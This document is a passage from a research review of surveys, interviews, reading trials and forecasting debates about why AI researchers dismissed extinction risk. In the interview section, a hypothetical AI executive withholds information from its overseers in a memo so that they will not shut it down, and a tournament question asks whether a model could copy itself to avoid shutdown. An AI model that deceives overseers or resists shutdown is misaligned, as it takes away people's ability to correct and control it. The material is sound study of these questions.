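| Money | Dietterich, as a feature of how his research is funded | Dietterich, of organisations that warn of extinction |
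| Career standing | Bengio, ambiguously | Hooker, of worried researchers at a conference |
| Self-image | Bengio | Bengio, of AI researchers generally; Krueger, of deep learning's pioneers |
| Empirical culture | Karnofsky; Riedl, who asks for credible evidence | Bengio, of his colleagues |
| Absurdity heuristic | Karnofsky, in part | Krueger, of his labmates |
| Unfamiliarity | Bengio; Carlini, before 2019 | Krueger, of his labmates |
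| Long timelines | Bengio; Carlini, in part | Bengio, of LeCun; Krueger, of the field |

Nobody in the table admits to having rejected the risk because it sounded like a film, and only Karnofsky, who was not a machine-learning researcher, admits to having discounted the people who raised it. The researchers attribute both reactions to other people. They mostly explain their own past views with more respectable reasons, such as thinking the danger was far off, thinking current systems were too weak, or wanting evidence. They may give these reasons because they are true or because they are less embarrassing, and we can't tell which from their statements alone. The main exception is Bengio's discussion of his self-image, though he admits only to the fairly mild fault of having wanted his work to be good.

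The AI winters are missing from the first column too. Bengio began his graduate studies in 1985 and lived through the second winter early in his career. His essay on the psychology of the disagreement would have been a natural place to say that the memory of failed promises had taught his generation to avoid the subject, but he doesn't say so. His silence is weak evidence against that explanation, though he was among the researchers here best placed to confirm it from experience.

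These accounts are more useful where they describe what researchers did than where they explain why. Bengio says that he searched ChatGPT for failures, and that he read Russell and carried on as before. Readers can accept both statements whether or not they think the risk is negligible. His explanation that he carried on to protect his self-image is an inference about his own mind, made after he had decided he was wrong. People are often poor judges of why they believed something, and hindsight makes an old doubt look like an evasion. If GPT-4 had disappointed him, he might now think he had been sensibly patient during those years.

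Nearly all scientists probably want to see their work as worthwhile, so finding that wish in a man who dismissed the risk doesn't establish that it made him do so. To explain the dismissal, the motive would have to be stronger or more common among those who dismissed the risk than among those who took it seriously. Krueger was also making a career in deep learning and was excited by its results, but he worried from the start. The motives he shared with his supervisor can't by themselves explain why they disagreed. One relevant difference was in their forecasts. In 2012, after watching Hinton's online lectures, Krueger had decided that human-level AI was more likely a couple of decades away than a century.

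## Surveys before 2023: how many dismissed the risk, and which researchers did

Surveys can show, within limits, how common dismissal was. First-hand accounts can't, because they come from people who have a change of mind to explain or a position to defend. Michie's 1972 poll had only 67 respondents, but larger surveys followed in the 2010s. The surveys discussed here all closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its release couldn't have affected the answers.

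### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would match a typical person in most professions by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom relied on such surveys in *Superintelligence*, and Oren Etzioni challenged them in MIT Technology Review in September 2016. Etzioni blamed Bostrom's influence for a series of headlines about killer AI, and set out to ask "the people who should really know".

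Etzioni asked AAAI fellows, who are distinguished members of the society, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. According to Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Etzioni defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni considered 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

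The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worriers as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom, too, thought the dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival, and had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's inference to ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change because most experts place them more than 25 years away.

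They were right about the inference, but the figure they offered instead was weak. They reported that in Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. According to Walsh, only 29 of the 100 answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The 15 per cent also covers both existential catastrophe and far less severe outcomes.

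Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, did not defend inferring safety from late dates. He welcomed the agreement that scientists should use data to assess the risk, and he apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The remark shows contempt for someone who raised the subject, which a poll about dates could not have measured. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Bostrom worked and Dafoe was a research associate, said that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell had found that the two surveys had similar results.

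Etzioni's poll is still good evidence that eminent AI researchers expected superintelligence to be far off, as the long-timelines account requires. A quarter of the fellows who replied said it would never come. That belief gave them a simple reason to dismiss warnings about it, whatever they thought of science fiction or Bostrom.

### What machine-learning authors expected

Three larger surveys did cover danger. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers who had published there in 2018, and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) surveyed those who had published there in 2021. All three teams told respondents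 to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Survey | When researchers answered | Authors contacted | Replies | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 9% |
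| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, some in March 2020 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 2% | 7% |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% |

The dip in 2019 may not be real. Most respondents that year saw a less demanding definition of HLMI, under which machines had to outdo the median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. The 373 people who answered the outcome question also included some recontacted from the 2016 survey. When Zhang and colleagues combined all five outcomes into a single score, that score did not differ significantly from 2016. The researchers surveyed did show some concern about harm from AI. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported from the same survey that respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons.

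The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2022, but researchers disagreed widely. Of those who responded, 25 per cent gave such an outcome no chance, 48 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent, and about a quarter fell in between. Some respondents were equally certain in 2019, when 11 per cent put all their probability on good outcomes. If dismissal means giving the risk a probability of zero, about a quarter of the field's active authors dismissed it in the summer before ChatGPT. But a researcher who answered 5 per cent may still have thought the subject a waste of time, and one who answered zero may have rounded down.

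### Accepting the problem but postponing the work

The 2016 and 2022 surveys asked whether researchers thought the subject deserved attention, which is closer to what dismissal means. Some respondents read a short passage in which Russell said that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He argued that a machine's objectives may not match human values, added the argument about power-seeking, and ended with the stories of the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice. Respondents then said whether the argument pointed at an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem now compared with others in the field.

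| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% | 24% |
| An important problem ("very important" in 2022) | 34% | 37% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Work on it now is less or much less valuable | 63% | 40% |
| Work on it now is as valuable | 28% | 33% |
| Work on it now is more or much more valuable | 8% | 27% |

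In 2016, 30 per cent of respondents rejected the problem and 70 per cent called it at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought working on it was less valuable than working on other things. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them accepted the problem but ranked it below other work in the field. This was roughly Ng's attitude in 2015, and it was far more common than the view that there was nothing to discuss.

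The long-timelines account explains this combination well, but the respondents did not give their reasons. Three-quarters of them thought the problem was at least as hard as other problems in the field, so some may have ranked it low because they saw no way to make progress. The empirical-culture explanation predicts that response, since nobody could yet experiment on the machines in question.

Shorter timelines alone do not easily explain the change by 2022. The combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in the 2022 survey. The wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time between the surveys. Meanwhile, the share who thought the work at least as valuable as work on other problems rose from 36 to 60 per cent. The two samples consist mostly of different people, and the field had grown enormously, so newcomers may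 have brought different attitudes. Still, concern appears to have grown before ChatGPT, while the forecast date moved only two years earlier.

These answers probably understate how many researchers dismissed the risk in daily life. Respondents were reacting to a well-known computer scientist's sober version of the argument, which set aside the conscious machines seen in films. The science-fiction and unfamiliarity explanations both predict that such a passage would persuade people. In 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI might arrive. But the surveys had no comparison group that gave its opinion without reading the passage, so they can't show how many minds it changed.

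The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 48 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022. This is weaker evidence of how many dismissed the risk, because the definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits, both of which a researcher can support without believing in any risk of catastrophe.

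### Seniority, employer and forecasts

If memories of the AI winters caused dismissal, the most senior researchers should have been the most dismissive. None of the three reports breaks down estimates of catastrophe by seniority, but Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor citation counts predicted when respondents expected HLMI. This counts slightly against the hype-backlash explanation, because researchers who had learned to distrust grand promises should have given later dates. But the sample included very few researchers who remembered the winters. On average, respondents had begun their doctorates long after the second winter ended, 8.6 years before the team collected the data in early 2017.

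Etzioni's fellows were much more senior than the conference authors, but comparing the two groups doesn't show whether views differed with seniority. The younger conference authors also put human-level AI decades away, so most of them would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" as well. The answer "never" might have separated the generations, but the conference authors had no equivalent option.

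The incentive explanation predicts more dismissal in industry than in universities. Again, the reports do not compare the two groups' views of the risk itself. Zhang and colleagues found that working in academia did not predict when researchers expected HLMI, but a company researcher could expect it early and still deny that it was dangerous. The 2023 round did compare the groups on risk, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the median estimate of existential risk was at least 5 per cent in both. Worry was therefore not confined to academics, though the two medians could still differ.

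Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the date respondents expected for HLMI was related to the effect they expected it to have on humanity, and found no significant link. This is only weak evidence against the long-timelines account, which predicts that people with later dates will be less concerned. Respondents judged the effect on the assumption that HLMI would arrive, which removes the main reason a distant date would make them less concerned. The score also averages good and bad outcomes, so someone who expects either a very good outcome or extinction can get the same score as someone who expects little change.

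Expected dates differed most between regions. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those with first degrees from North America. If long timelines explain why researchers dismissed the risk, the Asian group should have been considerably more worried. The 2016 paper does not report whether it was, but in the 2023 survey, people who had studied in Asia gave both earlier dates and higher risk estimates.

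### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The career-standing version of the incentive explanation predicts pluralistic ignorance, in which researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe. A survey can detect this only by asking people about their colleagues' views as well as their own. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked about both in May and June 2022. It gives a closely related example of the harm such mistakes can do, in which a young researcher avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks the community does not value it and reviewers will reject it.

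The team advertised the survey by email, on Twitter and at a conference. Its results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers in the main natural language processing (NLP) venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who had done so. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then predicted how many of their colleagues would agree.

One statement was that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed. Respondents could agree without fearing extinction, because the statement said only that such a catastrophe was plausible, and a nuclear war might leave many survivors. Some respondents rejected the statement because they found the comparison with nuclear war too strong, or because they thought people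 rather than machines make the decisions. The second objection resembles Samuel's reply to Wiener 62 years earlier.

Not everyone who agreed had Russell's argument in mind. Agreement was higher among women, at 46 per cent, and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field, at 53 per cent. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because existing technology has harmed them. Of those who thought NLP would be good for the world in future, 32 per cent still considered such a catastrophe plausible.

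The catastrophe item does not establish pluralistic ignorance. Michael and colleagues chart the predictions for it but do not discuss them or include the item among the misjudgements they highlight. The item would show pluralistic ignorance only if respondents had predicted a share well below 36 per cent. Their predictions for the nearest comparable items were accurate. For example, 58 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents predicted a similar split. If most respondents had been hiding their interest in the subject, they should have underestimated everyone else's.

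The same researchers badly misjudged their colleagues' views on other questions. Only 17 per cent believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but on average they predicted that 47 per cent did. They also underestimated by 19 percentage points how many colleagues thought most research in the field was of dubious scientific value. The method could therefore detect false beliefs about colleagues, and it found none about the importance of general AI. But it can't rule out pluralistic ignorance in earlier years such as 2014, before the subject became a familiar controversy.

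In this survey, 82 per cent of respondents in academia agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58 per cent in industry, which is a sign that employers can affect opinion. But any link between working in industry and being less worried about catastrophe was too weak to appear in the paper's list of the ten strongest links between demographic groups and answers.

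Another result is relevant to the hype-backlash explanation. Sixty-two per cent of respondents expected an "NLP winter" within 30 years, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half, and 30 per cent expected one within 10 years. Few of these respondents could have worked through the last AI winter, so their fear of another came either from older researchers or from the hype of their own time.

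### Who replied, what they read and who paid

About four in five of the conference authors did not answer, so their views are unknown. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article prompted by the 2023 round, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suggested that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. The 2016 data support her point about junior people. A random sample of non-respondents averaged 11.1 years in the field, two and a half years more than respondents, and about 4,500 citations, compared with 2,700. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but eminent researchers, like those whose dismissals became famous, were the kind of people least likely to reply.

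The organisers tried to avoid attracting only people worried about AI. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content, respondents could earn a financial reward, and in 2022 AI Impacts introduced the questionnaire as a study of progress in AI. Katja Grace, who led these surveys, says in the FAQ that she tried several logos in 2022, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response, though she admits this was not a careful experiment. She also reports that in 2023 people who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else.

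Even if everyone who ignored the 2022 survey would have answered zero, the 48 per cent of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent would still make up about 8 per cent of all the authors contacted. So at least some researchers in the field took the risk seriously. The claim that most did is much less secure, because it assumes that the majority who didn't reply would have answered like those who did.

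The wording is open to criticism too. Thomas Dietterich was invited to take part in the 2023 round but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that, as in earlier years, many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume HLMI would be built. Without that assumption, someone who gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster if it does, would put the overall risk from HLMI at 2.5 per cent. In 2022, however, AI Impacts also asked some respondents, without that assumption, how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was again 5 per cent.

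Another group in the same survey estimated the chance of such a disaster through human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than the 5 per cent for AI causing it in any way. AI Impacts suggests that the groups may have differed by chance, or that respondents may have found the more specific story more believable, as forecasters did when asked about an invasion of Poland. Either way, the difference between 5 and 10 per cent doesn't mean much.

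The figures may be wrong by far more than that. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". She replies that a person who means one in a million and wants a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that she knows of no other study with such a result. Her reply is reasonable for people who typed 20 or 50, but those near the median may have meant only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". This problem affects the questions about Russell's argument less because respondents did not have to give probabilities.

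The surveys' funding is another possible source of bias. The 2016 survey had support from FHI, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, all of which took the risk seriously. The 2019 survey had some of the same funders, along with others that had different interests, such as the OECD. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 survey but went bankrupt before paying for it. Grace answers that money for this kind of work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money raised specifically for the surveys went to respondents to reduce bias. But a critic would also expect sympathetic donors to fund this work readily. A better defence is that the 2019 team, which shared some of the same funders, published the lowest median of the three.

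Researchers studying disputes in their own field ran the NLP survey, and its questions ranged from peer review to carbon footprints. That makes it harder to dismiss as a product of the AI safety movement, although one of its authors, Samuel Bowman, had warned the year before that the field was complacent about dangerous AI.

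## Interviews, reading trials and debates: does hearing the argument change minds?

If researchers dismissed the risk because they had never heard the argument for it, a clear explanation should make them less dismissive. It should also help, though less reliably, if they had rejected the conclusion as absurd without looking at the reasoning. The conference surveys couldn't test this, but other studies recorded people's views after an interview, a short reading, a public talk or two months of organised debate.

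### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, about nine months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the website that hosts the transcripts, Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation offered payment for a conversation about the future of AI and did not mention AI safety, so it gave people worried about AI no special reason to accept. However, few researchers replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people, who may also be readier to accept a stranger's argument. The interviewees were about 31 years old on average, and 38 were doctoral students.

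Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to express all of those wishes mathematically, so the machine may pursue something slightly different. Gates then asked what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The next part of the story presented the argument about power-seeking. The executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval, so it gives them a one-page memo that omits some of the information. Gates asked whether such a system would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and whether that was dangerous.

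At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the claim about designers' intentions valid, and 40 never did. For the claim about shutdown, the numbers were 55 and 36. These totals overstate agreement with the arguments, because the analysis counted anyone who ever said "valid", even if they also said the claim was invalid. Of the 95 people who discussed designers' intentions, 58 called that claim invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both.

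The objections were mostly about engineering. Some interviewees expected researchers to solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI, or companies to catch them in testing. Others said that people have conflicting aims too, or that an AI system's aims need not match ours perfectly. The most common replies to the claim about shutdown were that nobody would design the system's objective that way and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees considered deliberate misuse a bigger problem. None of this is ridicule, but people tend to give reasons when an interviewer politely asks for them, even if they would have laughed at the question in casual conversation.

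About 76 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, and 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Of the roughly 57 who had not heard of alignment, 30 called the claim about designers' intentions valid. That is just over half, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who knew the term. These 30 fit the unfamiliarity explanation, because they accepted the argument once someone explained it to them. But nearly as many of those new to the term heard the same argument and were not convinced.

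Researchers' specialisms made a larger difference. In the safety category, which covered robustness, security, fairness, interpretability and similar subjects, 18 per cent of the 17 people never accepted the claim about designers' intentions, compared with 57 per cent of the 19 in computer vision. This supports the suggestion in Yampolskiy's catalogue that many researchers had the wrong expertise, but the groups were tiny and the safety category included a few people already working on long-term risk. Researchers who accepted both arguments also tended to have stronger citation records, which is not what we would expect if the self-image explanation were right. Academics accepted both arguments slightly more often than people in industry, but the difference was within the margin of error.

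Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that human-level AI would arrive eventually, and these people were more receptive to both arguments. When they expected it to arrive mattered less. Those who expected it in 50 to 200 years rejected the claim about designers' intentions more often than either those who expected it sooner or those who expected it later. People who gave distant dates were less interested in working on alignment, though, and nobody who ruled out human-level AI was interested. The long-timelines account predicts this pattern, since it holds that people accept that the problem is real but don't work on it. However, the evidence is incomplete because Gates tended not to ask about alignment work when an interviewee had rejected the arguments.

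Other interviewees left the problem alone because they assumed that companies, governments or society would deal with it. The interviews also give some support to Krueger's impression that colleagues hadn't thought about the question. Thirty people said at some point that human-level AI would never happen, but nine of them gave a date for it in the same conversation, which suggests that some had no settled opinion.

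Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees and heard back from 82. Of these, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask in which direction their beliefs had moved. Those who had accepted the claim about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect less often (45 per cent) than everyone else (about 60 per cent), so some people who reported an effect may have remembered the argument without being persuaded by it. None of the thirteen people who had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research later reported a new action. There was no comparison group, and people may have overstated the effect because they were replying to someone who had paid them and been pleasant to talk to.

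### Field's survey and its four readings

Severin Field used 42 of Gates's transcripts to write statements for the survey of 111 experts described earlier, so the survey's list of objections is not independent of them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about 10 per cent replied. The more familiar respondents were with instrumental convergence, the argument about power-seeking, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers.

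The paper's abstract understates how much researchers knew. It gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew it fairly well or well. In total, 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Many of the rest apparently understood the idea without knowing the name, because 51 per cent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

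A few people could have produced most of the correlation. The averages Field printed for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether the risks are overstated, compared with 3.13 for the whole sample. Suppose they also averaged two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 (both figures are invented). The gap between the seven and the rest would then produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other respondents. Field gives the correlation only for the whole sample, so readers can't tell how much of it would remain without the seven.

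The same arithmetic suggests that 14 people from industry answered, which is too few to test the incentive explanation. They were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27), as the explanation predicts, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. They were less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

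Field's survey also included a randomised trial, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated nine statements before and after. One text was by Stuart Russell, whose version of the argument the conference surveys had also used. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning largely about technologies other than AI, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which tells a vivid story about the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

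Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. After they read the texts, their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The texts had similar effects.

This result is only weak evidence against Field's own suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, because reading one excerpt does not make a person familiar with a subject. The sample was also small, with only 87 people reaching the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. A comparison between two groups of that size has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is very large for something people read in under five minutes. Agreement on some questions also could not rise much, since 77 per cent already agreed beforehand that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic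 risks.

Field also asked what readers had found implausible. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one wrote. Another compared a forecast based on growing computing power to Ray Kurzweil's books. The empirical-culture and hype-backlash explanations predict these complaints, but Field published only a selection of the answers, and the question invited criticism.

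### An audience that moved

People can change their estimates of AI risk after hearing the argument once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such changes at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35. Kestin raised counterarguments such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same questions before and after the talk.

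Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The shift was largest among people new to the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

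The speaker is an author of both the book and the study, and the audience had chosen to hear him. People answering moments after a persuasive talk may also report more worry than they will feel a week later. Few audience members were academics, let alone machine-learning researchers. The study does provide evidence of a difference between newcomers and everyone else, but newcomers may simply have had less settled opinions, which any confident speaker could have moved in either direction.

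### The forecasting tournament and the debate

Much longer exposure to the arguments shifted opinions less. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The four-stage tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. An automatically generated summary on Longterm Wiki puts the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters, with minimal convergence despite the debate. The organisers also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range estimates of the risk, whereas pluralistic ignorance would have led them to underestimate those estimates.

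The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed strongly. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, members of both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

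| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
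| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including large falls in population or well-being | 30% | 40% |

Both groups moved by a fifth relative to their starting points, but the concerned group was still more than 150 times as worried as the sceptics at the end. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had moved them.

The disagreement remained after the sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the work, so unfamiliarity can't explain it. A refusal to examine the argument can't explain it either, since each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out that group's opening point, that survival requires many things to go right.

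The simplest form of the long-timelines account fails here too, because both groups thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about what would follow, and their dates for when AI would take control of the future were four centuries apart. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived.

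The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would be more likely to change their minds. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups' median members by only 1.2 points, averaged over the possible results. The sceptics' preference for demonstrations resembles Steinhardt's contrast between engineers and philosophers, but most of them were generalist forecasters, so the preference is not unique to machine learning.

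A commenter on the institute's post responded to this stalemate by arguing that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good records of prediction, it is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. The commenter added that superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake, whereas people who have devoted their lives to AI safety lose a lot. Another reader thought that, bias aside, the sceptics' case was easier to make. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would come about, which takes more steps.

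Such a stalemate is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent reported some change, 24 per cent reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to four AI results that came true. Three of these were language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY).

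| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the group less worried about extinction underestimated it by more. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores do not show that the worried group had better judgment overall. Neither group beat a formula that simply extended existing trends.

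The scores are more informative about why people underestimated AI. Superforecasters are generalists, so most had no AI career to protect and no experience of an AI winter, yet they expected less progress than the experts did. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general either. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Capable people can evidently underestimate AI without the motives that the incentive and hype-backlash explanations attribute to machine-learning researchers. The researchers' error alone is therefore not evidence of those motives, though they may have contributed to it.

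### Why familiarity and worry go together

In Field's and Gates's samples, people who knew AI safety terms were more inclined to accept the case for the risk. The reading trial and the long debate, two of the stronger tests, give little evidence that this knowledge caused the concern. For many people, the concern probably came first and led them to read about the subject. Someone who finds the idea implausible at first stops reading after a page and never learns what instrumental convergence means, so a survey taken years later would make their doubt look like a result of ignorance.

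The Harvard audience offers a rough check on this. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so differences in familiarity should not simply have reflected who was interested. Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates of the risk. A proper test would randomly assign researchers to something substantial, such as a term's course on AI risk, or to an equally demanding course on another subject, and question them a year later. Field randomly assigned a reading that took only a few minutes, and the institute's debate lasted two months but had no comparison group.

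Even that test would miss some of the researchers who matter most to this question. Everyone in these studies had agreed to listen, but a researcher who thinks the topic is not worth discussing is unlikely to answer a stranger's email about the future of AI, and very unlikely to spend 80 hours on a debate about extinction.

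## Experiments on absurdity, fiction and funding outside machine learning

Researchers who refuse to discuss AI catastrophe seldom take part in studies of why they refuse. But several of the proposed explanations involve habits that other people should have too, and experimenters have looked for those habits in students, filmgoers, jurors and expert witnesses. Their results can provide independent evidence that a habit exists, but not that it caused machine-learning researchers to dismiss the risk.

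### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

The absurdity heuristic, as Yudkowsky stated it, leads people to reject a claim that resembles nothing they know. The closest experiments tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more inclined to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record were no different. Students who also explained the imagined outcome gave much the same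 answers as those who only imagined it, so imagining alone seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

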